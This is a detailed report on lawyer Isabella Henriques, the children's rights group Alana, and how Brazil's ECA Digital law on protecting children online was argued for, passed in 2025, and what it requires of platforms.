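# Isabella Henriques and ECA Digital, Brazil's law on protecting children online

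## Henriques, Alana and the case for company duties, 2006 to 2022

Isabella Henriques is a Brazilian lawyer who heads Alana, a non-profit children's rights organisation. Alana helped shape ECA Digital (Lei 15.211/2025), which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed on 17 September 2025. The law gives companies duties toward the children who use their social networks, games, AI chatbots and other digital products. Its nickname comes from the Estatuto da Criança e do Adolescente (ECA), Brazil's 1990 statute on the rights of children and adolescents.

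The case for such duties is much older than the law. Henriques developed her version over about sixteen years, starting with the narrower problem of advertising aimed at children.

### From television to virtual worlds

According to her curriculum vitae on the government portal gov.br, Henriques worked in law firms for ten years, where her early work included consumer disputes and freedom of expression cases. In November 2005 she defended a master's dissertation at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo on advertising that exploits children's lack of judgement and experience. In 2006 she published a book on abusive advertising to children and took charge of Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption"), Alana's programme against marketing aimed at children, which she ran until 2016. She became executive director of the Alana Institute in 2018 and of the wider Alana group in 2021. *Isabella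 Henriques*, a speaker biography from the data protection conference CPDP, also lists a seat on Brazil's National Council for Data Protection and Privacy and postdoctoral research in Cologne on children's rights and AI governance.

The early work was about marketing to children, mostly offline. In *Publicidade de alimentos dirigida às crianças*, Henriques (2009) addressed the Senate on food advertising, using a chart of child development that put the start of independent critical sense at ages ten to twelve. A 2007 complaint from Alana about child-directed marketing and tied sales led to a lawsuit against the food company Pandurata, according to Georgetown University's *Office of the Prosecutor of the State of Sao Paulo v. Pandurata*. By 2012 the marketing had moved online, and Instituto Alana (2012) complained to prosecutors about a toothpaste maker's web portal for children.

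Alana's first digital case came earlier, in February 2007, and concerned Habbo Hotel, a site run by the Finnish company Sulake. The site gave each user a room in a virtual hotel, with chat rooms, games and items for sale in "Habbo coins" that cost real money. The minimum age was 13, but much younger children used it. São Paulo's state prosecutors had opened an inquiry and asked Alana for technical advice. The fullest account is in *Crianças e adolescentes primeiro*, a history of ECA Digital published in March 2026 by Instituto Alana, which had campaigned for the law. In it, Alana says it warned the prosecutors about compulsive use, the lack of any age check, insecure personal data and unsuitable or violent content.

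Letters from the time confirm part of this. On 7 February 2007 Henriques signed a request from Instituto Alana (2007) to extend the inquiry to three more sites: Neopets, Spacekids and Level Up. Her most detailed complaint was about Level Up, which advertised its games as free, although players needed a paid access code and then bought credits to make the games more attractive. The site displayed official age ratings but had no effective way of keeping younger children out. In June she sent the prosecutors a second letter with more material (Instituto Alana, 2007). It described a web store that sold weapons for one of the games and an "access" item that let players above level five keep playing.

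These are still consumer complaints, framed in terms of advertising law. But the objection to Level Up is already about how the product works as well as its adverts, because it covers charges that come once a child is absorbed in a game and age limits that nobody enforces. One of the worries about Habbo was well founded. In 2012 Sulake muted chat across the whole site, including in Brazil, after evidence of sexually explicit material surfaced, The Next Web reported.

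### The older laws, and one obstacle

Brazilian law gave Henriques unusually extensive support for her case for company duties. Article 227 of the 1988 Constitution makes it the duty of family, society and the state to secure children's rights "with absolute priority". The ECA put that duty into statute, defining people under 12 as children and those from 12 to 17 as adolescents. It obliges everyone to prevent threats to the rights of both groups (article 70) and entitles them to products and services that respect their condition as people still developing (article 71). The consumer code, also from 1990, requires advertising to be recognisable as such and bans advertising that takes advantage of a child's poor judgement and inexperience. Lawyers call children "hypervulnerable" consumers because all consumers are in a weaker position than suppliers, and children are weaker than other consumers.

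Article 14 of the 2018 general data protection law (LGPD) extended this to personal data. Companies may process children's data only in the child's best interest, they generally need specific consent from a parent when the child is under 12, and they may not require a child to provide more data than a game needs in order to play it. Instituto Alana (2023) credits its own advocacy with getting article 14 into the law, but it made this claim in a dossier supporting Henriques's candidacy for the data protection council and may overstate its role.

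In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child published General Comment 25, which states that every right in the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies in full online. A general comment interprets a treaty and does not by itself bind companies, but Brazil has ratified the Convention. Alana produced an annotated Brazilian edition of the comment with São Paulo's prosecutors.

The obstacle was article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014. As first enacted, it generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Article 21 made an exception for nude or sexual images published without consent, for which a notice from the victim was enough. Article 19 was meant to protect free expression, since a company that risks damages over every post has good reason to delete anything doubtful. But it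 also meant that a family had to win a court order before the company could owe them anything for a post.

The rule was also harder on victims than some earlier case law. *Dever geral de cuidado das plataformas diante de crianças e adolescentes* (2021), a legal opinion by Ana Frazão that Alana commissioned, describes three approaches in Brazilian courts before 2014: no liability at all, liability for the risk of the business, and liability for platforms that ignored a complaint sent without a court order. Article 19 was close to the first approach.

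### Her argument

Henriques set out her reasoning in three short texts. One is her preface to Frazão's opinion. Another, Henriques (2021), in *Inteligência artificial e publicidade dirigida a crianças e adolescentes*, deals with advertising that uses AI. The third is an undated opinion piece by Henriques and Maria Mello, the coordinator of Criança e Consumo, in the political news outlet Congresso em Foco. It discusses recent attacks on Brazilian schools and appeared alongside news that the Chamber of Deputies had just postponed its vote on PL 2630, the "fake news bill". These details place it in early May 2023, about a year and a half after the other two.

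Henriques starts from child development. Children cannot tell an advert from the programme around it until they are about six to eight, and they do not grasp that its purpose is to persuade them until about 12. She takes this from a review of research on television commercials that Erling Bjurström wrote for the Swedish Consumer Agency in 2000. The review is reasonably good support for a ban on advertising to young children, but weaker support for claims about teenagers and recommendation feeds. For adolescents, she argues instead that profiling, the use of personal data to infer a person's interests, works without the user quite knowing what is happening. She also cites the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2020 recommendation to ban data-driven advertising to under-18s.

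Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told an Alana audience in 2022 that nobody at the company ever debated children's specific needs while she worked there. A presentation in the files of the Senado Federal quotes her. This is one former employee's recollection of one company, though she was in a position to notice such discussions.

A service funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay and the more data it has about them, and AI systems use that data to tailor adverts to each person. Henriques repeats a campaign group's figure that advertising technology firms collect 72 million data points on a child by the age of 13. She also discusses two talking dolls, Cayla and Hello Barbie. Consumer groups complained that Cayla was programmed to tell children how much she loved Disney films and Disney World, and Germany later banned the doll as an illegal spying device. Mattel promised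 never to use Hello Barbie's recordings of children for advertising, but it let parents listen to them. Henriques objects to that too, because she thinks children have some claim to privacy from their own families.

Henriques argues that parents cannot protect children online by themselves. She and Mello cite the 2021 TIC Kids Online survey, which found that 93% of Brazilians aged 9 to 17 had internet access, nearly all of them by phone, and that the guidance parents gave was related to their own schooling. A system that relies on parental supervision therefore protects some children much better than others, and the difference follows existing inequality.

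Article 227 puts the duty on "society" as well as on families and the state. Companies are part of society, so she concludes that technology firms, platforms and advertisers share the duty in whatever concerns them. Henriques (2019) applied the same idea outside the internet, closing a talk to the Chamber of Deputies about the children of imprisoned mothers with the line "other people's children are also our responsibility". She and Mello asked for children to be protected "on the Internet (and not from it!)" rather than kept offline.

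The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also the easiest to dispute. Article 227 does not mention companies, so Frazão relies on the doctrine that constitutional rights bind private parties directly, even without a statute, especially when one side is far stronger than the other. She acknowledges that scholars disagree about this and cites Gustavo Binenbojm, who fears that applying the doctrine without limit would stifle private autonomy but accepts it where one party is clearly more powerful. A global platform dealing with a ten-year-old seems a very clear example. Even so, the doctrine supports only a general duty to take care of children and does not specify what a company has to build.

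### The duty of care

Frazão's opinion was the first serious attempt to close that distance. Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, finished it in October 2020, and Alana published it in November 2021. She starts from the principle of good faith in contracts. In 1994 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, held a bank responsible for a car stolen from its customer car park, because by offering the space the bank had taken on a duty to protect the people who used it. Frazão argues that platforms have contracts with their users too, and the courts had long accepted that people who use a "free" service are still consumers, because the company profits indirectly. She concludes that platforms owe their users a duty of care, which means foreseeing and reducing harm before it happens. How much care they owe depends on how foreseeable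 and how serious the harm is and on the size of the company, and the standard is higher for children.

She makes two arguments for holding platforms liable despite article 19. The stronger is that the article covers only harm from content posted by third parties, so the ordinary rules of liability apply to adverts that a platform itself sells and data that it collects. She also argues that even for users' posts, judges must read article 19 together with the Constitution and the ECA, so a platform may be liable for keeping up a post harmful to a child after an ordinary complaint. On this second point, she concedes that the literal text supports the opposite reading and that the courts had neglected the duty of care.

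Frazão's most far-reaching argument, which draws on a British proposal by Lorna Woods and William Perrin, is that the duty should apply to a platform's architecture and not only to individual posts. She uses YouTube as an example throughout. In a 2016 Brazilian survey, 48 of the site's 100 most-watched channels showed content aimed at children up to 12 or watched by them. Autoplay was on by default, and the recommendation system promoted whatever held attention. A company could change these features without reading users' messages, and the duty requires only reasonable measures against foreseeable harm, so it does not amount to a general obligation to monitor users. Henriques and Mello also attribute much of the risk to children to platforms' design and business models.

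### Parents, self-regulation and free expression

YouTube's terms of use reflected the opposite view. Users had to be at least 13, those under 18 declared that they had a parent's permission, and a parent who allowed the use became responsible for the child's activity. This view is reasonable in that parents know their children better than a company does, and families differ over what a 12-year-old should watch.

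Frazão agrees that parents have a duty to supervise but denies that it cancels the company's duty. She argues that an amusement park that does not check children's height cannot escape liability by pointing out that a father brought the child in, and that the consumer code voids contract clauses that shift a supplier's responsibility onto someone else. She adds that the platform's own small mobile players, autoplay and links from one video to the next made supervision harder.

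The analogy works well for responsibility but less well for practicality. A ride attendant can see how tall a child is, but a website has to find out its user's age, and most ways of doing so involve collecting more data about everyone, including children. In 2020, opening a Google account took little more than typing in a date of birth, next to a help text mentioning that some features had age requirements. Frazão calls this almost an incentive to lie. She surveys the methods that the British data protection regulator suggested, which include self-declaration for low-risk services, estimates from behaviour, checks by third parties, and identity documents where the risk justifies them. She insists that platforms do more than ask users their age, but does not settle which method Brazil should use.

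In her 2021 article, Henriques accepted that social norms, market commitments and software code should limit conduct online alongside the law, but she and Mello rejected relying on self-regulation alone. Frazão explains that voluntary measures leave the company to decide when, why and how far to act.

Free expression and free competition were the objections that had won in court. A table of rulings on gov.br includes a São Paulo appeal decision, published in April 2010, that relied on both principles to reject prosecutors' attempt to restrict Ambev and Pepsi's advertising to children. Henriques replies that the Constitution protects the expression of thought, art and journalism but never mentions commercial expression, and that in any case the absolute priority of children is a binding rule, which outranks a principle open to balancing. She takes the second point from Marcelo Gomes Sodré,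 who supervised her doctorate and sat on the advisory council of Criança e Consumo. She considers the question settled, citing later judgments of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça against advertising to children. She has a fair case on advertising, but the objection is still strong for a teenager's own posts or a video that a feed stops recommending, which her reply does not cover.

Frazão maintained that platforms already owed all of this and that no new statute was needed. Her opinion also contains two reasons somebody might want one. No Brazilian law explained how to identify a child online, and a family suing alone faced a far stronger opponent. Meanwhile, Alana was preparing for legislation. In 2021 it held a workshop with the research institute ITS Rio, whose report offered Congress technical material on protecting children online. Henriques defended her doctoral thesis, on the duty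 to guarantee children absolute priority in the digital environment, on 31 October 2022, the same month Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced PL 2628/2022.

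## How the bill became law, October 2022 to September 2025

PL 2628/2022 started in July 2021 in the office of its author, Senator Alessandro Vieira. His staff were sorting evidence for the Senate's iniquiry into the government's handling of Covid-19, and their volunteer fact-checkers talked on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. An aide's son showed the staff how Discord worked, and they concluded that children had no protection there. This account comes from Instituto Alana's history of the law, which quotes Vieira's chief of staff, Elaine Gontijo. The office then asked Alana and ITS Rio for a technical note with suggestions for a bill. The two organisations recommended that it cover parental controls, loot boxes (paid random rewards in video games) and child labour online, especially the work of child influencers.

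Another institute, Legal Grounds, wrote the first draft. Pepe Tonin, who advised Vieira and two deputies, revised it with Marina Pita, who had worked for Alana until 2020. The digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, Alana and others contributed before Vieira filed the bill on 18 October 2022, and Alana was unusually well placed among them.

The original text, which appears in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 10ª Reunião* (2024), already covered any digital product aimed at children or likely to be accessed by them, wherever the company was based, and required the most protective privacy settings by default. Article 8 banned loot boxes as illegal gambling. Under Article 10, services that children might use had to curb advertising directed at children. The article listed typical features of such advertising, including childish language, cartoons and collectible gifts.

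### Lessons from the "fake news" bill

Vieira was also the author of PL 2630/2020, which would have made social networks and messaging services more transparent and given them responsibility for fighting disinformation. The Senate passed it by 44 votes to 32 on 30 June 2020, less than two months after he filed it. In the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, technology companies and the right campaigned against it. Google displayed its opposition on its search page, and YouTube told creators that the bill would let the government control central aspects of the platform. Protesters at Brasília airport told arriving deputies that anyone who voted for censorship would lose the protesters' votes. The bill stalled in May 2023 and has never had a final vote.

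Gontijo recalls meetings where opponents agreed to a point in the morning, then released a video attacking the senator that afternoon. Tonin says the office learned to go slowly, through every procedural step, and to share the drafting and the credit. The children's bill also had a much narrower subject than PL 2630, and Vieira's staff sought out conservatives early, above all Senator Damares Alves, a former minister under President Jair Bolsonaro. Vieira filed the children's bill before PL 2630 stalled, so the first lessons came from the early attacks on PL 2630, and that bill's failure later confirmed them.

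Most campaigners were still working mainly on PL 2630 at that point. Its April 2023 version included age checks, parental tools and a ban on profiling for advertising, all of which later appeared in the children's bill.

### The Senate and the fight over advertising

The Senate's human rights committee backed the bill on 14 June 2023. Alana's book says the rapporteur, Flávio Arns, toughened it at this stage by treating loot boxes as gambling. That seems to be a mistake, because the original text already treated them that way, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022* (2022), the official record of the bill's progress, lists no amendments from that committee.

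The bill was most contested in the constitution and justice committee, where Senator Jorge Kajuru was rapporteur. He presented three versions of his report in November 2023, and the number of amendments he proposed rose from seven to twelve. Maria Mello of Alana says that broadcasters lobbied hard over the article on advertising and that Kajuru's changes allowed for adverts directed at children.

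Instituto Alana's *Manifestação sobre relatório do Projeto de Lei nº 2628/2022* (2023) objected that such advertising was already illegal. In February 2024, Criança e Consumo's *Nota Conjunta PL 2628/22* (2024) argued that Brazilian law banned all advertising to children, while Kajuru's report would ban only advertising that broke certain parameters. On that reading, the bill could have reduced the protection children already had. The note also complained that the Senate had held no public hearings. Another campaign group, Sleeping Giants Brasil, wrote to every senator on the committee.

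Kajuru rewrote his report, and the committee approved it on 21 February 2024. According to Alana, the new version dropped the article allowing advertising to children but kept the ban on using their personal data to target them. It also required companies to remove content that violated children's rights and to report sexual abuse material. Samara Castro, a government official, traces much of Kajuru's text to the response to the 2023 school attacks.

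The communication and digital law committee then held two hearings, on 14 and 15 May 2024. Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital* (2024) lists thirteen participants at the second, including speakers from Google, YouTube, Meta and TikTok, but not Henriques. Fábio Meirelles, speaking for the presidency's communications office, asked for an explicit duty of care and pointed out that the bill had no regulator to enforce it. He said Mello had spoken the day before. Alana also sent the committee six written recommendations.

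Arns, now rapporteur again, accepted part of an amendment from Alves and rejected one from Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The committee approved Arns's version on 27 November 2024. Hamilton Mourão, who had been Jair Bolsonaro's vice-president, chaired the meeting, according to Senado Federal's *Parecer (SF) nº 334, de 2024* (2024). The committee's decision was final unless a tenth of all senators appealed. None did, so the bill went to the Chamber on 10 December without a vote of the full Senate.

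Alana had meanwhile been gathering evidence of public support. In September 2024 it published a survey of Brazilians by the polling institute Datafolha. Of respondents, 87% said social media companies did less than they should to protect children and adolescents, 93% said young people were becoming addicted to social media, and 92% said it was very hard for children to defend themselves against violence and unsuitable content. Almost all (97%) wanted companies to take measures such as asking users to prove their identity, handling complaints better, banning advertising to children and not offering autoplay or infinite scroll.

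These figures are good evidence that people were dissatisfied, but weaker evidence of support for any particular rule. The 97% covers four very different measures, and someone who wants better complaint handling may not want to show a platform an identity document.

### A slow strategy and a sudden opening

The Chamber's communication committee received the bill in March 2025, and campaigners expected trouble there. Humberto Ribeiro of Sleeping Giants says one of the first amendments would have limited the law to platforms made for children, which would have excluded the big social networks. His organisation wanted an urgency motion, which takes a bill out of committee and straight to a vote of the whole house. Alana thought rushing could mean immediate defeat, and preferred to keep the bill in committee and win over more parties.

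The rapporteur, Jadyel Alencar, was a first-term deputy from the centre-right Republicanos party. He counts more than seventy technical meetings and three public hearings on the bill. In May, Deputy Laura Carneiro filed an urgency motion with signatures from left and centre-right parties. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, put the motion on the agenda but did not call a vote, and promised to return to it in August.

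Pressure for regulation was already growing. In April, eight-year-old Sarah Raíssa Pereira de Castro had died after inhaling deodorant. She had watched TikTok videos that promoted this as a challenge. On 26 June the Supreme Court weakened the protection that article 19 of the Marco Civil gave platforms. It ruled that they must act preventively and can be liable for unlawful posts even without a court order.

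On 6 August 2025 the YouTuber Felipe Bressanim Pereira, known as Felca, published *Adultização* ("adultification"), a video of more than an hour. It showed influencers putting children in sexualised or other adult situations for money, and Instagram's recommendation system promoting such material. The video had over 30 million views within a week. By 20 August a deputy was citing 45 million, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025).

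Deputies responded with more than sixty new bills by Alana's count, and about eighty according to Correio Braziliense (2025), a Brasília daily. The government saw an opportunity too. Correio Braziliense's *Proteção à criança reabre debate sobre regular redes* (2025) reported on 13 August that the government would soon send Congress its own bill on platforms' liability for users' content. That bill would have reopened the argument that had stopped PL 2630, and the government eventually held it back and supported Vieira's.

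### Henriques and Motta

On Monday 11 August, Henriques wrote personally to Motta to ask for a meeting, and he agreed to meet that Wednesday. This account is from Thaís Bilenky, a political journalist who wrote a chapter of Alana's book and interviewed Motta for it. Nearly thirty civil society representatives attended the meeting. Motta opened by repeating his plan for a working group, which would have thirty days to turn all the new proposals into a common text.

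Henriques spoke first. She supported the working group but said one of the bills, PL 2628, was already at an advanced stage. It had passed the Senate, and Alencar had spent months negotiating it with companies, campaigners and deputies from left and right. She asked Motta to set up the group but let this bill go first. The others agreed with her. Motta replied that he had not known the bill was so advanced, and he questioned Vieira and Alencar, who were both in the room. He said the suggestion made sense but he had to take it to the party leaders.

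Alana's patience in committee had given Henriques her best argument, and the urgency motion Sleeping Giants had favoured let Motta act on it quickly. A dispute over an amnesty for the rioters of 8 January 2023 delayed the leaders' meeting to 19 August. Late that afternoon, with four deputies registered as present, Motta called the urgency motion and declared it approved in about five seconds. Ricardo Salles of the right-wing Novo party ran to the microphone to demand a recorded vote, and Motta told him he was too late. One chapter of the book puts this vote on 20 August, but Correio Braziliense's *Proteção infantil avança, contra vontade da oposição* (2025) confirms the 19th.

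### The opponents' case

Opposition deputies said the bill would let the executive censor its opponents, and threatened to obstruct the vote. The lawyer André Marsiglia made the complaint more precisely in the Chamber's general debate on 20 August, summarised in Câmara dos Deputados' *Sumário da Sessão nº 154.2025* (2025). He objected that the bill provided for the immediate removal of content and the suspension of networks without a court decision, and said Brazil needed enforcement more than new laws. Jamil Assis of the Sivis institute welcomed the bill's parental supervision and age checks but warned of overblocking, where companies delete lawful material to be safe.

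Sóstenes Cavalcante, who led Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) in the Chamber, told campaigners that the law should pursue "CPFs, not CNPJs", the tax numbers of people and companies. In his view, the person who exploits a child is responsible, not the platform. He also complained that the bill burdened social networks more than television stations.

Companies mostly criticized the bill's scope and wording. Conselho Digital, an industry body, called for technological neutrality and legal certainty in its *Comentários ao substitutivo do PL 2628/22* (2025). The *Nota Técnica PL 2628/2022* (2025), which the news agency Agência Pública published with a report on lobbying by technology companies, warned of excessive data collection through age checks and disproportionate limits on access to information. It also argued that the rules could discourage people from making legitimate content for children,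 a risk that the bill's supporters rarely discussed.

Flora Santana, a lawyer at Sleeping Giants, answered Cavalcante with an analogy similar to Frazão's amusement park. The police deal with people who fight at a rodeo, she said, but the organiser still has to provide guards and an ambulance. Rodolfo Canônico of the group Family Talks addressed the worry about removing lawful posts when he went through the bill with Deputy Bia Kicis, a PL member who had been inclined to vote against it. He told her that the bill would make platforms explain their removals, which would help politicians who lose posts without knowing why. Alves told critics that the text dealt only with children and that they had probably not read it.

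A law that covered only products made for children would have missed most of the problem. The 2025 TIC Kids Online survey found that 33% of children aged nine and ten used social media, even though networks such as TikTok and X set a minimum age of 13.

Alencar also made concessions:

- **The regulator.** Kicis wanted it attached to the judiciary instead of the executive. Bilenky writes that Alencar kept it out of the executive's hands by having the law itself provide for an independent body. His adviser, Stefani Vogel, says he kept the regulator but left fines and suspensions to the courts. These are quite different concessions, and the book does not reconcile them.
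- **Reports of harmful content.** Nikolas Ferreira, another PL deputy, wanted to limit who could make them. Alencar accepted his list: victims, their parents or guardians, prosecutors and organisations that defend children's rights.
- **Censorship.** Vogel says Alencar added an "anti-censorship clause" forbidding the regulator to censor or to persecute anyone for their ideology.

Alencar was also wary of the phrase "duty of care", which the government had wanted in the bill. The phrase was central to Ana Frazão's opinion for Alana. He told Correio Braziliense that European law turns the idea into specific obligations, and that importing the term without defining it precisely would create ambiguity.

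### The votes

Henriques spoke in the general debate on 20 August. According to the official summary, she repeated her case for shared responsibility, cited the Datafolha survey in support, praised Motta and asked deputies to pass the bill. Two of her colleagues, Mello and Tayanne Galeno, also spoke. Of nearly forty speakers, only Marsiglia opposed the bill outright. Meta's representative described the company's own safety work and did not attack the bill.

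The Chamber approved the bill at about eleven that night by a symbolic vote, in which the president declares a result without recording individual votes. Correio Braziliense's *Proteção infantil é aprovada* (2025) confirms the procedure. Cavalcante, who had threatened to block the bill a day earlier, now supported it. Motta called the result a consensus. Support was certainly very broad, but a symbolic vote cannot show how many deputies had doubts.

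Vogel later said that Henriques's direct intervention with Motta had kept the bill with Alencar and guaranteed its approval. It is plausible that she kept the bill with Alencar. Motta set up a working group to merge dozens of bills, which could easily have produced a different text under another rapporteur, but he let PL 2628 go ahead of it. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wrote the day after the vote that a movement led by Alana had been decisive in winning Motta's support. Both sources have an interest, since Vogel worked for Alencar and Data Privacy Brasil belonged to the movement.

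The second half is overstated. People at the meeting reminded Motta that the urgency motion had been first on the agenda for 6 August, before Felca's video could have had any effect. The session collapsed because deputies protesting against Bolsonaro's house arrest had occupied the podium, and Motta needed hours to retake his chair. He badly wanted a success that left and right could share, and the video made this bill the obvious choice. Alves, Kicis and Ferreira then made it difficult for their allies to call it a left-wing censorship law. Henriques probably influenced which bill passed, and how soon, more than whether Congress acted.

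The bill went back to the Senate because the Chamber had changed the text. Itabira Online reported that the Senate approved it on 27 August, also by a symbolic vote. Senators Carlos Portinho, Luis Carlos Heinze, Jaime Bagattoli and Eduardo Girão asked for their opposition to be recorded. Arns accepted most of the Chamber's version but rejected its article regulating loot boxes and restored the Senate's ban on them.

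Some people in the government then wanted to attach the new law to a broader effort to regulate social networks. Legislators and campaigners warned them that this could cause both to fail. President Lula signed ECA Digital on 17 September 2025, and a provisional measure issued the same day cut the time companies had to prepare from twelve months to six.

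## What the law signed in September 2025 requires

ECA Digital applies to any information technology product or service that is aimed at children and adolescents in Brazil or that they are likely to access, wherever the company is based (art. 1). The official text, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), lists apps, games, operating systems and app stores among these products, and excludes the open technical protocols that the internet runs on (art. 2).

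### Likely access

Article 1 gives three criteria for whether children are likely to access a service: they are sufficiently likely to use it and find it attractive, they can reach and use it with considerable ease, and it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development, especially if it is built for social interaction and large-scale sharing.

The article joins these criteria with "and" but calls them "situations", and it does not state whether a service must meet all three. Requiring all three would be much more sensible, because almost any free website is easy to use, and if one criterion were enough, the law would cover a town hall's tax page. But Waldemar Ortunho, president of ANPD, the data protection authority that enforces the law, said that likely access "can be any site or app" (Correio da Manhã, 2026). Companies have complained to ANPD that the article's wording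 creates legal uncertainty, though Maria Mello of Alana thinks their main grievance is the short deadline. The wording was looser still in August 2025, when article 3 of *PL 2628/2022* (2025) extended priority protection to anything that children "could" use.

Under article 39, many of the duties vary with the size of the company, its number of users and how much control it has over the content. Services whose catalogue is chosen or licensed in advance, as with much film streaming, are exempt from most of those duties if they follow age ratings, offer parental controls and accept complaints. These rules partly address an objection in the industry's *Nota Técnica PL 2628/2022* that the bill treated search engines like social networks, but the law does not include the separate category for search engines that the industry wanted.

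### Prevention, protection, information and safety

Article 5 gives companies duties of prevention, protection, information and safety. In its book, Instituto Alana describes these together as a duty of care, the central idea of an opinion by Ana Frazão that the institute published in 2021. The law never uses that phrase, and it mentions "care" only in article 3, under which parents owe their children active and continuous care online.

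The industry note had asked Congress to replace "duty of care", which it considered undefined, with the child's "best interest". It also wanted a paragraph explaining that interest in terms such as privacy, safety, health and meaningful access to technology. Article 5 now contains a very similar paragraph. But this was more a victory on vocabulary than on substance, because the next three articles contain much of what Frazão wanted:

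- **Reducing risk (art. 6).** From the design stage onwards, companies must take "reasonable measures" to keep children away from six kinds of harm: sexual exploitation and abuse; violence, bullying and harassment; encouragement of self-harm, drug use and similar dangers; gambling, alcohol, tobacco and other products barred to minors; predatory or misleading advertising; and pornography. The duty expressly covers the risk that a service recommends such material, as well as the risk that a child finds it.
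- **Protective defaults (art. 7).** Services must start in the most protective privacy setting available. Children and their guardians may choose a weaker one, but only with clear information about what they are choosing.
- **Managing the product (art. 8).** Companies must manage the risks that their features pose to children's health and safety, check content against Brazil's official age ratings, and adopt default settings that avoid compulsive use.

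The note had also criticized "reasonable measures" as vague and an earlier list of harms for including anxiety and depression, on which experts disagree. The final text kept "reasonable measures" but removed anxiety and depression. "Reasonable" is vague, but a more exact set of measures would probably have gone out of date quickly.

Article 17 requires parental supervision tools to limit, by default, features that artificially prolong use, such as autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications. Alana's book describes such features as "explicitly prohibited", which is too strong, because the law says "limit" and lists them as part of the minimum settings for supervision tools. Infinite scroll is not among the article's examples, although the words "other features" could cover it. The general duty in article 8 protects children whose parents never open those tools, but it does not mention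 autoplay, so a company could argue that it had avoided compulsive use in some other way.

The same tools must let parents restrict purchases, see the total time spent and identify the adults a child is talking to (art. 18). Companies may not design interfaces that push people into weakening these protections. Both the note and Conselho Digital asked for parental controls that respect adolescents' growing autonomy, and the note warned that strict controls in troubled families could cut teenagers off from support and reporting channels. Article 17 recognizes progressive autonomy, but article 18 gives parents the same powers over a 17-year-old as over a seven-year-old.

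Article 20 bans loot boxes in games that children are likely to access, "in accordance with" the game's age rating, which suggests that games rated for adults can still include them. Games with chat must limit interaction by default so that parents have a chance to consent (art. 21).

### The Supreme Court's ruling on article 19

The Supreme Court weakened article 19 of the Marco Civil in June 2025, so platforms can be liable for unlawful posts without a court order, according to Instituto Alana's summary of the ruling.

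The ruling concerns liability for unlawful posts, whatever the age of the person harmed. ECA Digital protects only minors, but it regulates the product as well as the posts, so a company can breach article 7 with its default settings even if nobody has posted anything unlawful.

Like the ruling, article 29 of the new law requires no court order for the removal of content. The article does not depend on the ruling, so a successful appeal against the ruling would not by itself restore the old protection for material harmful to children. Lucas Borges, an adviser to ANPD's board, says in Alana's book that the ruling was still open to appeal and would be crucial for interpreting the law, especially on liability for systemic failures. He describes it as a decision about the duty of care, so that phrase, which Congress left out of the law, may return through the courts.

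### Finding out a user's age

Services that offer anything unsuitable or illegal for under-18s, such as pornography, must reliably verify users' ages each time they access the material, and can no longer rely on self-declaration (art. 9). Pornography sites must also stop minors from opening accounts. Alana's leaflet on the law, *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes. Até agora*, has a heading announcing the end of self-declaration, which is accurate for article 9. Other services must have "mechanisms" to provide experiences suited to a user's age (art. 10), and the law does not expressly forbid them to start by asking for a date of birth. They must also have their own means of keeping children away from unsuitable content (art. 14), and asking only for a date of birth would be a poor one.

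Under article 12, app stores and operating systems must establish each user's age or age range by proportionate, secure and auditable means, and pass an "age signal" to apps through a software interface. Apps must be able to receive the signal, but they must still carry out their own checks. A minor needs a parent's consent to download an app, and a parent's silence does not count as consent.

The industry's main objection was about privacy. At that stage, the bill mentioned only age "verification", which the note took to mean documents or confirmation by a trusted third party. It argued that companies would then collect identity photos or bank details from minors even for low-risk services, increasing the risk of leaks and identity theft. It proposed age estimation instead. Users would declare their age, and software would compare it with their behaviour and language. Only users who claimed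 to be adults but whom the software estimated to be minors would have to show a document.

This proposal is reasonable for most services, and the law leaves room for it. The chapter's title uses *aferição*, a broader word than verification, and article 12 accepts an age range. But estimation also intrudes on privacy, because a company has to analyse what people do to guess how old they are. This affects adults as well as children. *Proteção Infantil na Internet*, a presentation by Brazil's Ministry of Justice and Public Security on implementing the law, warns that all users will have to go through age checks, which must take account of privacy risks.

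The law offers several safeguards in reply:

- Companies may use data collected to verify a child's age for that purpose only (art. 13), and may not build advertising profiles from it (art. 26).
- App stores and operating systems must share as little as possible, and may not give apps continuous, unrestricted access to children's personal data (art. 12).
- Regulations may not create mass or indiscriminate surveillance (arts. 34 and 37).
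- The government may regulate or certify age-checking technology, but must consult the public when it does so (art. 11).

The first safeguard restricts what a company does with a document after collecting it, but doesn't protect against leaks. The age signal addresses this better, because an app can learn that a user is a young teenager without seeing an identity card. It also makes a few companies responsible for the first check on almost every phone. The note raised another difficulty that the text does not clearly resolve. A company can use a search history to help estimate age, but it also keeps that history for other reasons. Article 13 covers data "collected for" age verification, so it probably doesn't cover a history the company already held.

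No method will catch everyone. Ricardo Horta of the Justice Ministry compares the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but work together because the holes do not line up.

Article 24 requires the accounts of children "up to 16" to be linked to a guardian's account. Alana reads this as under 16, although the words could include 16-year-olds. The article is in the chapter on social networks, but its first sentence refers to any product that children are likely to access, so it is unclear whether it applies only to social networks. If a child has no linked guardian, the company must prevent anyone from lowering the account's protection. The law does not set a minimum age for social media.

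### Advertising profiles and recommendation feeds

Article 22 forbids companies to use profiling, emotional analysis, or augmented or virtual reality to target commercial advertising at children and adolescents. Article 26 prohibits building behavioural profiles of minors to target such advertising, even from data about groups. The industry note described a ban on personalised adverts for under-18s as positive, but proposed exceptions for measuring adverts, preventing fraud and choosing adverts by context. The law lists no exceptions and probably does not need them, because both articles restrict profiling only when it is used to target commercial advertising.

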